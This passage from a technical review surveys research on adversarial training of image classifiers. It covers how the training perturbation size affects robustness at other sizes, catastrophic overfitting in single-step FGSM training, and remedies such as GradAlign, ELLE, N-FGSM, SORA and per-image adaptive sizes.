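One of their datasets illustrates this with two examples of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a classifier with no constant term. Ordinary training converges to weights in the ratio 2:1. Adversarial training with perturbation size c = 0.125 gives 3:1. At c = 0.25, the attacker can reduce the first example's second input to zero, and training gives that input no weight. The worst attack on this classifier changes only the first input, while the worst attacks on the other two change both.

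The convergence is very slow. On this dataset, the distance from the final direction eventually shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and this ratio is still about 0.19 after a million steps. The classifiers that people train in practice may therefore be some way from the theoretical direction.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analyse a model in which the direction changes smoothly with the training size. The examples of each class form a Gaussian cloud. The two clouds have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. Fitting μ and Σ by maximum likelihood gives a linear classifier with weights

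w = Σ⁻¹μ

If the inputs are independent, each one's weight is its mean divided by its variance. An input that hardly varies can therefore get a large weight even if its two class means are close together. Such an input is a non-robust feature.

Adversarial training fits the same model to the worst version of each example within an ℓ2 size of ε. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, the learned mean stays the same and the learned covariance becomes

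Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here I is the identity matrix. The term 1/λ is zero without an attack and grows roughly as √ε for small ε. As 1/λ grows, the learned covariance increasingly resembles a multiple of the identity. The classifier then treats all inputs as about equally variable, and inputs that hardly vary lose their extra weight.

Suppose there are two independent inputs, the first with a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second with a mean of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The formula gives the following weights for 1/λ = 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and the accuracies follow from the Gaussian distribution.

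| Training | Weights | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 size 0.1 | ℓ2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 : 20 | 99% | 91% | 1% |
| Weak adversarial | 1 : 7.8 | 98% | 92% | 14% |
| Stronger adversarial | 1 : 1.7 | 91% | 87% | 63% |

The stronger training is by far the best defence at size 0.5 but the worst of the three at size 0.1. It gives up most of the second input's weight because a large attack can reverse that input, but against a small attack the second input would still have been useful. (The formula is exact for a slightly relaxed version of the training problem. The relaxation matters less as the number of inputs grows, so two inputs can only illustrate the effect.)

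A larger training size doesn't always change the model, however. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study linear models that predict a number instead of a class. Under the worst attack of size δ, the squared error on one example is

( |y − x·β| + δ‖β‖ )²

where β holds the weights and ‖β‖ measures how far an attack of size 1 can move the prediction. For ℓ∞ attacks, ‖β‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. With more weights than training examples, many models fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training picks the one with the smallest ‖β‖, and picks the same one for every training size up to a threshold that depends on the data. Beyond the threshold, the model no longer fits the data exactly, and at a large enough training size all its weights are zero. With a single training example,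 both changes happen at the same point, when the attacker can erase the example completely.

They also bound the error at test sizes other than the training size. For the model that fits the data exactly, the bound amounts to

√(error under attack at δ_test) − √(clean error) ≤ δ_test‖β‖

The square root of the expected squared error therefore grows at most linearly with the size of the test perturbation, with no abrupt change at the training size. In classification, the margin also shrinks steadily, but the predicted class changes only when the perturbation reaches the input's threshold. How quickly accuracy falls above the training size therefore depends on how many inputs have thresholds just above it.

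### When a larger training size makes robustness worse

In the results so far, training with larger perturbations has lowered accuracy only on small test perturbations. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that it can also lower accuracy at the perturbation size used in training.

In their model, one input carries all the information about the class. It is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining inputs are noise, here with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change only the informative input, and by less than r/2, so that input's sign always gives the correct class. The training set has n examples of d inputs each, with n smaller than d − 1.

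With so few examples, the noise alone is enough to separate the training set. Some direction through the noise inputs puts every training example on the correct side by a margin γ of roughly √(d/n). Adversarial training, run to convergence, gives weight a to the informative input and weight b to this noise direction so as to maximise

a(r/2 − ε_train) + bγ, with a² + b² = 1

The best a is proportional to r/2 − ε_train, and the best b is proportional to γ. A larger training size therefore moves weight from the informative input to the noise, because the attack makes the informative input look less useful and leaves the noise alone. On new examples the noise has nothing to do with the class, and the error rate under a test attack is

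Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / γ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This error rises with the training size at every test size below r/2. For example, with 1,000 inputs, 50 training examples and r = 12, γ is about 4.5. Under a test attack of size 4.5, ordinary training has an error rate of about 2%, while training at 4.5 has one of about 31%.

The result depends heavily on the attack. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, which could change the noise inputs too, so that adversarial training would also penalise the weights on them. The theorem does extend to small ℓ1 attacks, for which the best perturbation again changes only the informative input. Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10 with an attack that blacks out a 2 × 2 patch of the image. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary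 training when there were few images, and a lower one when there were many.

A similar problem with ordinary norm-bounded attacks has weaker theoretical support. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) derives an upper bound on the gap between a model's adversarial loss on new data and on its training data. The bound grows with the perturbation size used in training, and for a fixed number of training steps, one of its terms doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. However, the bound can grow without the gap itself growing.

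### The same networks attacked at several sizes

In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained a separate ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 at every whole-number perturbation size from 0 to 12 (in units of 1/255), then attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at several sizes. For five of these networks, the table gives the percentage of test images each classified correctly.

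| Training size | Clean | Test size 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.58 | 18.15 | 1.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 88.79 | 77.85 | 56.39 | 35.31 | 19.37 | 9.63 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 88.09 | 79.08 | 65.46 | 50.31 | 36.20 | 24.41 | 15.48 |
| 8 | 84.63 | 76.69 | 68.50 | 58.60 | 48.77 | 39.64 | 31.17 |
| 12 | 83.50 | 71.01 | 65.20 | 58.97 | 52.53 | 45.67 | 39.27 |

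Training at a small size gives poor protection against large attacks. The network trained at size 2 has 77.85% accuracy at that size but only 19.37% at size 8, where the network trained at size 12 has 52.53%. Some protection does carry over to larger sizes, since the undefended network has zero accuracy at size 8. The protection also fades gradually, whereas the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply just above its training size.

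Training at the largest size can give less protection against small attacks than training at a smaller size. At test size 2, the network trained at 12 has 71.01% accuracy, about eight percentage points less than the network trained at 4, even though its training also allowed every perturbation of size 2. This is consistent with the nesting of perturbation sizes, which only requires the network trained at 12 to do at least as well at test size 2 as at test size 12, where it has 39.27% accuracy. Nesting doesn't determine how it compares with a different network.

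Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the eight-point difference. The network trained at size 12 is 4.6 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained at size 4. Attacks of size 2 then lower its accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 9.0 for the other network. So small attacks cause it to misclassify more of the images it had classified correctly, even though it trained against much larger attacks. Perhaps training at size 12 does little for images that it can't protect against attacks of that size, including some that it could have protected against attacks of size 2.

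In the full set of networks, the best training size is 4 for test size 2, 8 for test size 4, and 10 for test size 6. For test sizes of 8 and above, the best is 12, the largest size Sridhar and colleagues tried. They therefore recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training size above the expected attack size until the error on validation images starts to rise.

The exact best training size is uncertain, however. At test size 6, all the networks trained at sizes from 8 to 12 had accuracies between 58.6% and 59.1%. The sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, so these networks are practically tied. The best training size may also depend on the size of the network. Sridhar and colleagues trained the larger WideResNet-28-10 only at even sizes. At test size 8, the one trained at 10 did best, with 55.81% accuracy, compared with 53.72% for training at 8 and 54.67%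 for training at 12. The harm from training at too large a size is much clearer. At test size 2, the WideResNet trained at 4 had 82.67% accuracy and the one trained at 12 had 71.20%.

The undefended ResNet18 had much shorter training than the robust networks and classifies only 85.58% of clean images correctly, about ten points below the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The table therefore doesn't show that mild adversarial training improves clean accuracy.

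Training at large perturbation sizes also helped less against common image corruptions, such as blur and weather effects, which aren't designed to fool the network. Sridhar and colleagues tested the ResNet18 networks on corrupted images and found an average accuracy of 66.0% without adversarial training, 81.97% with training at size 2, and 69.37% with training at size 12.

### Features that several classes share

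In the Gaussian model, training with larger perturbations lowers the weight of patterns that a small attack can reverse. Training with large perturbations may also discard patterns that survive the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

A network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the features computed by its second-to-last layer. For each class, Wei and colleagues attacked the test images and averaged how much each feature contributed to the class's score. They then took the cosine between these lists of contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. A higher total means the network relies more on shared features. With ten classes, and each pair counted in both orders, the maximum is 90.

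CIFAR-10 networks were trained at three perturbation sizes, and each was measured at the point in training where it was most robust. The total was 25.6 for training at 8/255, 18.9 at 12/255 and 17.5 at 16/255. Part of this drop may come from the test attacks, if they were also larger for networks trained at larger perturbation sizes.

A simplified model suggests why training at a larger perturbation size discourages shared features. The model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one feature. A feature has mean strength μ and standard deviation σ when present, and is zero when absent. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε, which is less than μ/2. The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to each of its two shared features.

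Take an image of class 1. Its own feature separates it from both rivals. The feature it shares with class 3 separates it only from class 2, and the feature it shares with class 2 separates it only from class 3. The attacker can therefore aim at whichever rival the image is less well separated from. On average, the weaker of two independent Gaussian features has strength μ − σ/√π, so the average margin under attack is

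w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

Training in this model maximises the average margin minus a penalty on large weights. It therefore uses the shared features only when ε is below ½(μ − σ/√π), while the class's own feature keeps a positive weight until ε reaches μ/2. If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, for example, training stops using the shared features at ε ≈ 0.36.

In this model, dropping the shared features reduces robust accuracy. Wei and colleagues prove that the chance of the correct class beating any given rival under attack increases as w₂ rises from 0 to w₁. The random errors in two independent features partly cancel, so using both is more reliable than using one. Training still drops the shared features because it maximises the average margin rather than the number of correct answers. Real networks use a different loss, so the model shows only that training can drop features that improve robust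 accuracy.

A network trained at 12/255 may have lost shared features that would have helped it against attacks of size 2/255, which would help to explain the CIFAR-10 grid. But as the training size grows, reliance on shared features seems to rise at first and then fall, much as accuracy at test size 2/255 does. Ordinarily trained networks scored much lower on the measure of this reliance than adversarially trained ones usually do, although Wei and colleagues used clean images for that comparison.

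The perturbation size used in training also affects how performance changes late in training. After robust accuracy on new images peaks, it often declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Wei and colleagues found that this decline was mild at 2/255 and more severe at larger sizes up to 8/255. In the network trained at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5% by the end of training, and the measure of shared features fell from 25.6 to 9.0. The declines were smaller at 12/255 and 16/255, which Wei and colleagues attribute to these networks having learned fewer shared features in the first place.

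### What a leaderboard at one size can show

The best-known ranking of defences, RobustBench, compares ℓ∞ defences on CIFAR-10 at a single size, 8/255. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In late 2020, the best model on the list had a robust accuracy of 65.87%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, when it had 98 models in this category. The best was a WideResNet-94-16 that was adversarially trained and then modified with a technique called MeanSparse, and it had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images.

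These two figures give only loose limits on the model's accuracy at other sizes. If its true robust accuracy at 8/255 is 75.28%, then by nesting, its accuracy is between 75.28% and 93.6% at 2/255 and between zero and 75.28% at 12/255.

The ranking of the models could also change with the test size. Attacking the same models at several sizes would show whether it does. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a testing framework, describes such a set-up, with ten RobustBench models and five ℓ∞ sizes from 0.01 to 0.3. The ranking does reverse for two of Sridhar and colleagues' networks. The one trained at 12/255 does 16 percentage points better than the one trained at 4/255 when both are tested at 8/255, but eight points worse at 2/255.

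## Single-step training: robust at full size, fooled at smaller sizes

FGSM training takes much less computation than PGD training, but every step has the full size ε, so it only trains the network to be correct at the end of the step. The network may still be wrong partway along. On CIFAR-10, this failure can develop within about one epoch (one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images. Wong, Rice and Kolter identified this collapse in 2020 and called it catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the attack rather than to the training images, and the same pattern appears on test images.

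### Two ways to resist a full-size attack

Suppose training uses FGSM at ε = 0.3, and the margin of one image at distance t along the attack direction is 1 − 5t. The full step brings the margin down to −0.5, so the network is wrong there and training has to change it. One solution is to flatten the line to 1 − 2t. The margin at the full step is then 0.4, and the network is correct all the way along. Another is to bend the line into the one-unit classifier from the start of this report:

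m(t) = 1 − 10t + 20 · max(0, t − 0.15)

The margin at the full step is now 1, but the network is wrong between 0.1 and 0.2.

FGSM training favors the bent line because its loss at the full step is lower. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), that loss is 0.31 for the bent line and 0.51 for the flattened one. If training used the worst loss anywhere within 0.3, as the min-max problem requires, it would favor the flattened line, whose worst loss is 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the bent one. The bend even lowers the image's threshold size, from 0.2 before the repair to 0.1.

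As before, scaling up a perturbation fails on the bent line, but an adversarial example allowed at one ε is still allowed at any larger ε. FGSM accuracy on this image is 100% at ε = 0.05, zero at 0.15 and 100% again at 0.3, while true robust accuracy drops to zero and stays there as ε grows.

### What happens partway along the step

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked for such bends in real networks. They took the images that the network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along each step. They define distortion as the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of those points.

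They measured distortion on CIFAR-10 during 200 epochs of fast adversarial training, Wong and colleagues' version of FGSM training, which starts each step from a random point. With ε = 8/255, distortion appeared at the 22nd epoch, just as accuracy under 7-step PGD collapsed. It disappeared at about the 45th epoch, and robustness returned. Distortion came back at about the 72nd epoch, and the network never recovered. Networks trained with multi-step attacks never showed distortion.

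In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show how badly scaling up can fail. They attacked two PreActResNet-18 networks, a collapsed one trained with FGSM and one trained with PGD, at several perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Training | Attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.17 | 91.33 | 58.07 | 49.33 | 41.18 |
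| FGSM | PGD | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10-step PGD | FGSM | 70.87 | 64.14 | 50.86 | 40.66 | 31.47 |
| 10-step PGD | PGD | 70.50 | 63.10 | 45.94 | 30.32 | 16.96 |

Multiplying an FGSM perturbation of size 3/255 by 5/3 gives the FGSM perturbation of size 5/255, apart from clipping at the limits of the pixel range. The FGSM-trained network misclassified 61.83% of the images at 3/255 but 8.67% at 5/255. At least 86% of the images it misclassified at the smaller size were therefore classified correctly when the perturbation was magnified. For the undefended AlexNet that Luo and colleagues tested, at least 85% of the errors remained after magnification.

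The PGD rows are consistent with persistence because the collapsed network's accuracy stays near zero at every size. The rise from 0.04% to 0.07% at 13/255 is three images in 10,000 and must come from the attack failing.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found the lowest accuracy at about 20% of the FGSM step, which is 1.6/255 for a network trained at 8/255. Multi-step attacks also need less of their perturbation budget after the collapse. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the average length of such an attack's perturbations fell along with robust accuracy during FGSM training. The collapse was detectable from the shrinking perturbations of even a two-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time.

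The collapsed network of Kim and colleagues classified FGSM images more accurately than clean test images, at 95.1% compared with 84.5%. When they attacked only the images that the network already classified correctly, accuracy over the whole test set was 84.4%. FGSM therefore broke almost none of the correct predictions and corrected about two thirds of the wrong ones. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, and the network may have learned to recognise that label from the perturbation.

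### Does the bend cause the collapse?

Kim and colleagues suggest that the errors partway along the step cause catastrophic overfitting. The timing in their experiment fits, but the order of events is less clear in a more detailed record from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who resumed training a PreActResNet-18 just before its collapse and tested it batch by batch.

For the first 140 batches, the network was robust, and longer FGSM steps were more damaging than shorter ones. Between batches 140 and 392, PGD accuracy fell to zero, while accuracy at 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM step rose until all three were almost equal. Accuracy at 20% of the step began to fall only after batch 392. In this run, then, the FGSM direction first became harmless at every tested length, while PGD found errors in other directions, and shorter FGSM steps became more damaging than longer ones later.

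They also trained on perturbations from one-step DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves the image about that far, so its perturbations have no fixed length. PGD accuracy again fell to zero, but longer steps in the DeepFool direction still did more damage than shorter ones. The perturbations had instead become too short to be useful for training. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore occur without shorter steps becoming more damaging than longer ones, although in FGSM training the two tend to occur together.

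A general loss of linearity may be the better explanation. Teymourian and colleagues compared the loss gradient before and after each training step. The cosine between the two began to fall around batch 3,775 of an FGSM run, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged around batch 3,825. The 50-batch gap doesn't prove causation, but it shows that the loss function was becoming less linear before robustness disappeared.

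### Training on the shortest step that fools the network

The remedy of Kim and colleagues keeps the direction of the single step and changes its length. For each training image x with label y:

1. Compute the full single-step perturbation δ, from a random start as in fast adversarial training.
2. Divide δ into c equal parts, and classify x and the points x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c, …, x + δ.
3. Find the smallest multiple j, counting zero, at which the prediction differs from y. If there is none, set j = c.
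4. Update the network's weights on x + jδ/c.

On the bent line above, dividing the full step into four parts puts the test points at 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.3. The network is wrong at 0.15, so it trains on that point, where the margin is lowest. Three parts would be a worse choice for this line, because 0.1 and 0.2 are the edges of the wrong interval. The test can miss any wrong interval narrower than the spacing between its points. The rule also picks the shortest step that causes an error, which may not have the highest loss.

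Early in training, the network gets most images wrong even when they are unperturbed, so it trains on them as they are. The average perturbation then grows as the network improves. Giving every image that epoch's average perturbation size did not prevent the collapse, so the method depends on fitting the size to each image.

The extra test points cost only forward passes, with no further gradients to compute. These are the results of Kim and colleagues on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs at ε = 8/255:

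| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 50-step PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Step fractions, c = 3 | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 3.9 |
| Gradient alignment | 83.9% | 44.3% | 31.7% | 13.6 |
| 2-step PGD | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 4.5 |
| 7-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 11.1 |

Testing fractions of the step prevented the collapse and took about 20% more time than fast adversarial training. Two-step PGD took slightly longer still, and its robust accuracy was about two points higher, though that gap is comparable to the variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the step-fraction method again prevented the collapse, with 7.8% robust accuracy compared with 10.3% for two-step PGD.

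On the CIFAR-10 training images, the method reached nearly 100% accuracy under 7-step PGD and showed no distortion. Its much lower accuracy on test images is therefore due to ordinary overfitting, which checking the middle of each step doesn't prevent.

### Penalising bends in the loss

Another approach keeps the full step and penalises the network when its loss bends. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed gradient alignment (GradAlign) in 2020. It compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η within the permitted size, and adds to the training loss

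λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the penalty is zero. In collapsed networks, the two gradients tend to be nearly perpendicular.

With only one input, as on the ray above, the cosine is either 1 or −1. The flattened line has no penalty. On the bent line, the slope reverses at 0.15, so a quarter of the random points between −0.3 and 0.3 give a cosine of −1 and a penalty of 2λ. The penalty therefore favors the flattened line during FGSM training.

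Comparing gradients makes training slower, as the 13.6 hours in the table show. ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares losses instead. It draws two random points a and b within the permitted size and a third point c on the line between them, a fraction s of the way from a to b. The penalty is proportional to

( L(c) − (1 − s)·L(a) − s·L(b) )²

Here a is the clean image, b is the full step and c is the midpoint. On the bent line, the loss is 0.31 at both ends and 0.97 in the middle, which gives a penalty of about 0.44. The penalty on the flattened line is about 0.0001. Qin and colleagues' local linearity error also measures departure from linearity, but it takes the worst case, which requires a search for each image.

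Teymourian and colleagues tested single-step methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was 47.0% for GradAlign and 45.1% for ELLE, compared with 50.6% for 10-step PGD training. GradAlign's clean accuracy was 82.4%, higher than the 79.9% of their own method, SORA. This does not support their argument that GradAlign reduces clean accuracy by also constraining the network in harmless directions.

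How well both penalties work depends on the setting. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue, GradAlign at its usual strength collapsed to 0.8%, and quadrupling the strength raised this to only 8.7%. ELLE reached 40.5% there, but on larger networks its penalty could grow large enough to cause numerical overflow.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) introduces SEAT, another method that aims for a locally linear loss. Its plots show that an FGSM-trained network makes errors over an interval partway along the step, while a SEAT-trained network makes none. Training with larger perturbations also made SEAT networks more robust, and helped the step-fraction method to a lesser degree. It did not help plain FGSM training, which collapsed.

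### Adding noise before the step

Fast adversarial training adds random noise to each image before computing the step, then clips the result back to within ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that this helps because clipping shortens the perturbation. Some support comes from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who trained at ε = 8/255 and avoided the collapse by cutting the FGSM step to 5/255 or less.

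But they also lengthened the perturbation, by keeping the noise and no longer clipping. The largest size they could use without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255, and accuracy at 8/255 under 50-step PGD rose from 43.6% to 47.6%. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, goes further by doubling the noise.

The typical changes below are root-mean-square values, calculated assuming that the noise is independent of the gradient's sign. The largest sizes come from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, except the one for N-FGSM, which is the largest that Teymourian and colleagues tried.

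| Method | Noise per pixel | Step | Clipped to ε? | Typical change per pixel | Largest size without collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | – | 1.00ε | 5/255 |
| Random start | up to ε | ε | yes | 0.82ε | 8/255 |
| Random start, unclipped | up to ε | ε | no | 1.15ε | 11/255 |
| N-FGSM | up to 2ε | ε | no | 1.53ε | 16/255 |

N-FGSM tolerates the largest perturbation size before collapsing, but it should collapse first if longer perturbations caused the collapse. The training schedules differed, but hardly enough to explain a complete reversal of the expected order.

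Teymourian and colleagues attribute the success of noise to varied perturbations, which they say stop the network from overfitting to one magnitude. Individual pixels do change by varying amounts under N-FGSM, but the noise largely cancels across the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, so the distance moved along the sign direction varies by only about 2% of ε. The noise pushes the image sideways rather than making the step end at a quarter or half of its length. Two N-FGSM perturbations of the same image have a cosine of only about 0.43, even if their gradient signs agree completely. Variety in direction is thus a more plausible explanation than variety in size, though it doesn't explain why the network still classifies images correctly in the middle of the step.

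### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA estimates where along the step the loss is highest. Let g be the loss gradient at the start of a step of length α, p its sign, and g′ the gradient at the end. If the loss along the step is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate from ‖g‖₁ at the start to p·g′ at the end. The loss is highest where the slope reaches zero, at

α* = α / (1 − r), where r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

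If r is 1, the slope hasn't changed, and the method uses the longest step allowed. If r is −1, the slope has exactly reversed, and the best step is half that length. On the bent line, the logistic loss has equal and opposite slopes at 0 and 0.3, so the formula gives 0.15, the point of highest loss.

Training already computes both gradients, one when creating the attack and one when updating the weights, so the estimate adds almost no computation. SORA averages r over recent batches and uses the average for the next batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, limits the step to 2ε, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*. On PathMNIST, removing the random draw changed PGD accuracy only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature estimate reduced it to 17.2%.

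Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA on CIFAR-10 with N-FGSM and two other single-step methods. ATAS, from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), takes shorter steps on images with large gradients, because training collapses first on those images. MultiGrad computes gradients from several random starts and changes only the pixels where all the gradients have the same sign. The team measured robust accuracy under 10-step PGD, apparently at the perturbation size used in training.

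| Method | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 41.91% | 8.86% | 83.89% |
| MultiGrad | 48.22% | 0.00% | 74.87% |
| N-FGSM | 48.73% | 29.23% | 61.20% |
| SORA | 48.64% | 27.12% | 67.66% |

(For MultiGrad at 8/255, they also print 43.33% in one table, but that matches its accuracy under AutoAttack and is probably a slip.)

MultiGrad collapsed completely at 16/255. ATAS nearly did, and its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.29 points. N-FGSM and SORA did not collapse. N-FGSM was about two points more robust, but SORA was more than six points more accurate on clean images, so neither is clearly better on CIFAR-10.

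SORA's advantage is much larger on PathMNIST. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it reached 35.5% accuracy, while N-FGSM fell to 1.9%. But Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's settings using PathMNIST and took N-FGSM's settings from earlier work. With a smaller step, N-FGSM reached 37.1% under 10-step PGD, compared with 43.6% for SORA. Ten-step PGD training reached 54.5%, so single-step training still trailed multi-step training even when it avoided the collapse.

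On CIFAR-10, single-step training with SORA also preserved a nearly linear response at small sizes. For a network trained this way at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM fell steadily from 69.4% at 3/255 to 32.9% at 17/255. Accuracy under PGD was only 0.4 points lower than under FGSM at 3/255 and 1.2 points lower at 5/255, so an attacker gained little by changing direction or stopping early. The gap grew to 7.8 points at 9/255 and 18.8 at 17/255. In the collapsed FGSM-trained network, the gap was already 38 points at 3/255 and 91 at 5/255. The two networks had the same architecture and training images, so whether the response stays nearly linear across perturbation sizes can depend on the training method.

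## Training with mixed perturbation sizes

In the CIFAR-10 results of Sridhar and colleagues, no single training size gave the best robustness at every test size, which is a reason to train on several sizes at once. However, if attacks of every size push an image in the same direction, adding attacks of size 4/255 to those of size 8/255 introduces no new direction. Mixing sizes would then only change how much weight training gives to each distance along that direction.

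### What mixing does to a linear classifier

For a two-class linear classifier, the worst margin at size ε is m − ε‖w‖₁, so the logistic loss under attack is

loss(ε) = log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

This loss rises with ε for any non-zero weights, so training on the worst loss over several sizes is the same as training on the largest size alone. The same holds for a neural network if the attack always finds the worst perturbation, because a larger size allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

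Averaging the loss over the sizes does use all of them. But every term depends on the weights only through the margin and ‖w‖₁, so there is still a single penalty. To see how hard each size pushes ‖w‖₁ down, differentiate the loss with the margin held fixed:

pressure(ε) = ε / (1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖₁))

In the earlier example with 784 pixels, ‖w‖₁ is 15.68 and m is 1.568, so the threshold size is 0.1. Averaging over sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gives the following.

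| Size | Loss | Pressure on ‖w‖₁ | Share of the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.376 | 0.016 | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 21.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.757 | 0.165 | 71.6% |

The loss also pushes the margin up, with a strength equal to the pressure divided by ε. Summed over the three sizes, the ratio of the pressure to this upward push is 0.141. For this example, averaging over the three sizes therefore moves the weights in exactly the same direction as training at the single size 0.141.

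That equivalent size grows as the classifier improves. If the margin were three times as large, so that the classifier withstood all three sizes, the equivalent size would be 0.170. Doubling all the weights, which doubles both m and ‖w‖₁, raises it to 0.194. On examples where the classifier withstands every size, training on the mixture therefore ends up close to training at the largest size. Over a whole dataset, mixing also changes how much each example counts, so no single size reproduces its effect exactly, but mixing adds no new attack direction.

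Mixing perturbation sizes can help more when networks behave less linearly. The attack may miss adversarial perturbations smaller than its full step, and the largest size may be too large for some images or for a network early in training.

### Random sizes for a one-step attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet networks with one-step attacks and found that a fixed perturbation size ε made the networks robust only at that size. They therefore drew a random ε for each image from a normal distribution centred on zero and cut off at 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. With their standard deviation of 8, ε is below 8 for about seven images in ten.

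The bent line from the discussion of single-step training shows why this could work. With a full step of 0.3, FGSM training favored the bent line over the flattened one, even though the bent line leaves the network wrong between 0.1 and 0.2. If each step instead has a random length between 0 and 0.3, a third of the steps end where the network is wrong. The average loss is then about 0.60 for the bent line and 0.41 for the flattened one, so training favors the flattened line.

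In this case, mixing sizes corrects a flaw in the attack. PGD can already produce perturbations of any size up to the limit, so random sizes are less necessary with it. Even for a one-step attack, testing fractions of the step on each image finds the errors more directly than choosing a length at random.

### Fitting the size to each image

A fixed perturbation size can be too large for some images and too small for others. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, give the example of a CIFAR-10 image of a bird that has images of deer within 8/255 of it. A network robust to every perturbation of up to that size would have to classify those deer images as birds. Other images keep their class under much larger changes.

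Their method stores a separate ε for every training image and updates it in each epoch:

1. Attack the image with PGD at its stored size plus a small increment γ. If the network still classifies it correctly, use the larger size.
2. Otherwise, attack at the stored size. Keep that size if the network withstands the attack, and reduce it by γ if not.
3. Average the result with the stored size, so that the size changes smoothly, and train on a PGD attack of the new size.

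Training starts with a few epochs (usually ten on CIFAR) at a uniform perturbation size, because a randomly initialised network misclassifies nearly every image, which would shrink all the sizes at once. Images that the network misclassifies even without an attack enter training unperturbed.

On CIFAR-10, training with mixed perturbation sizes instead of a fixed 8/255 raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy from 86.85% to 91.34% and its accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 from 44.84% to 46.54%. A ResNet-18 gained about four points on clean images and lost about one under attack. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet gained nine points on clean images and lost about one under attack.

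Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at fixed perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255, and so on up to 8/255. Their adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these. Under small attacks, the adaptive network did slightly worse than the network trained at 2/255, but under larger attacks it did better than all the fixed-size networks. This is the best evidence here that mixing sizes has benefits that a well-chosen fixed size doesn't.

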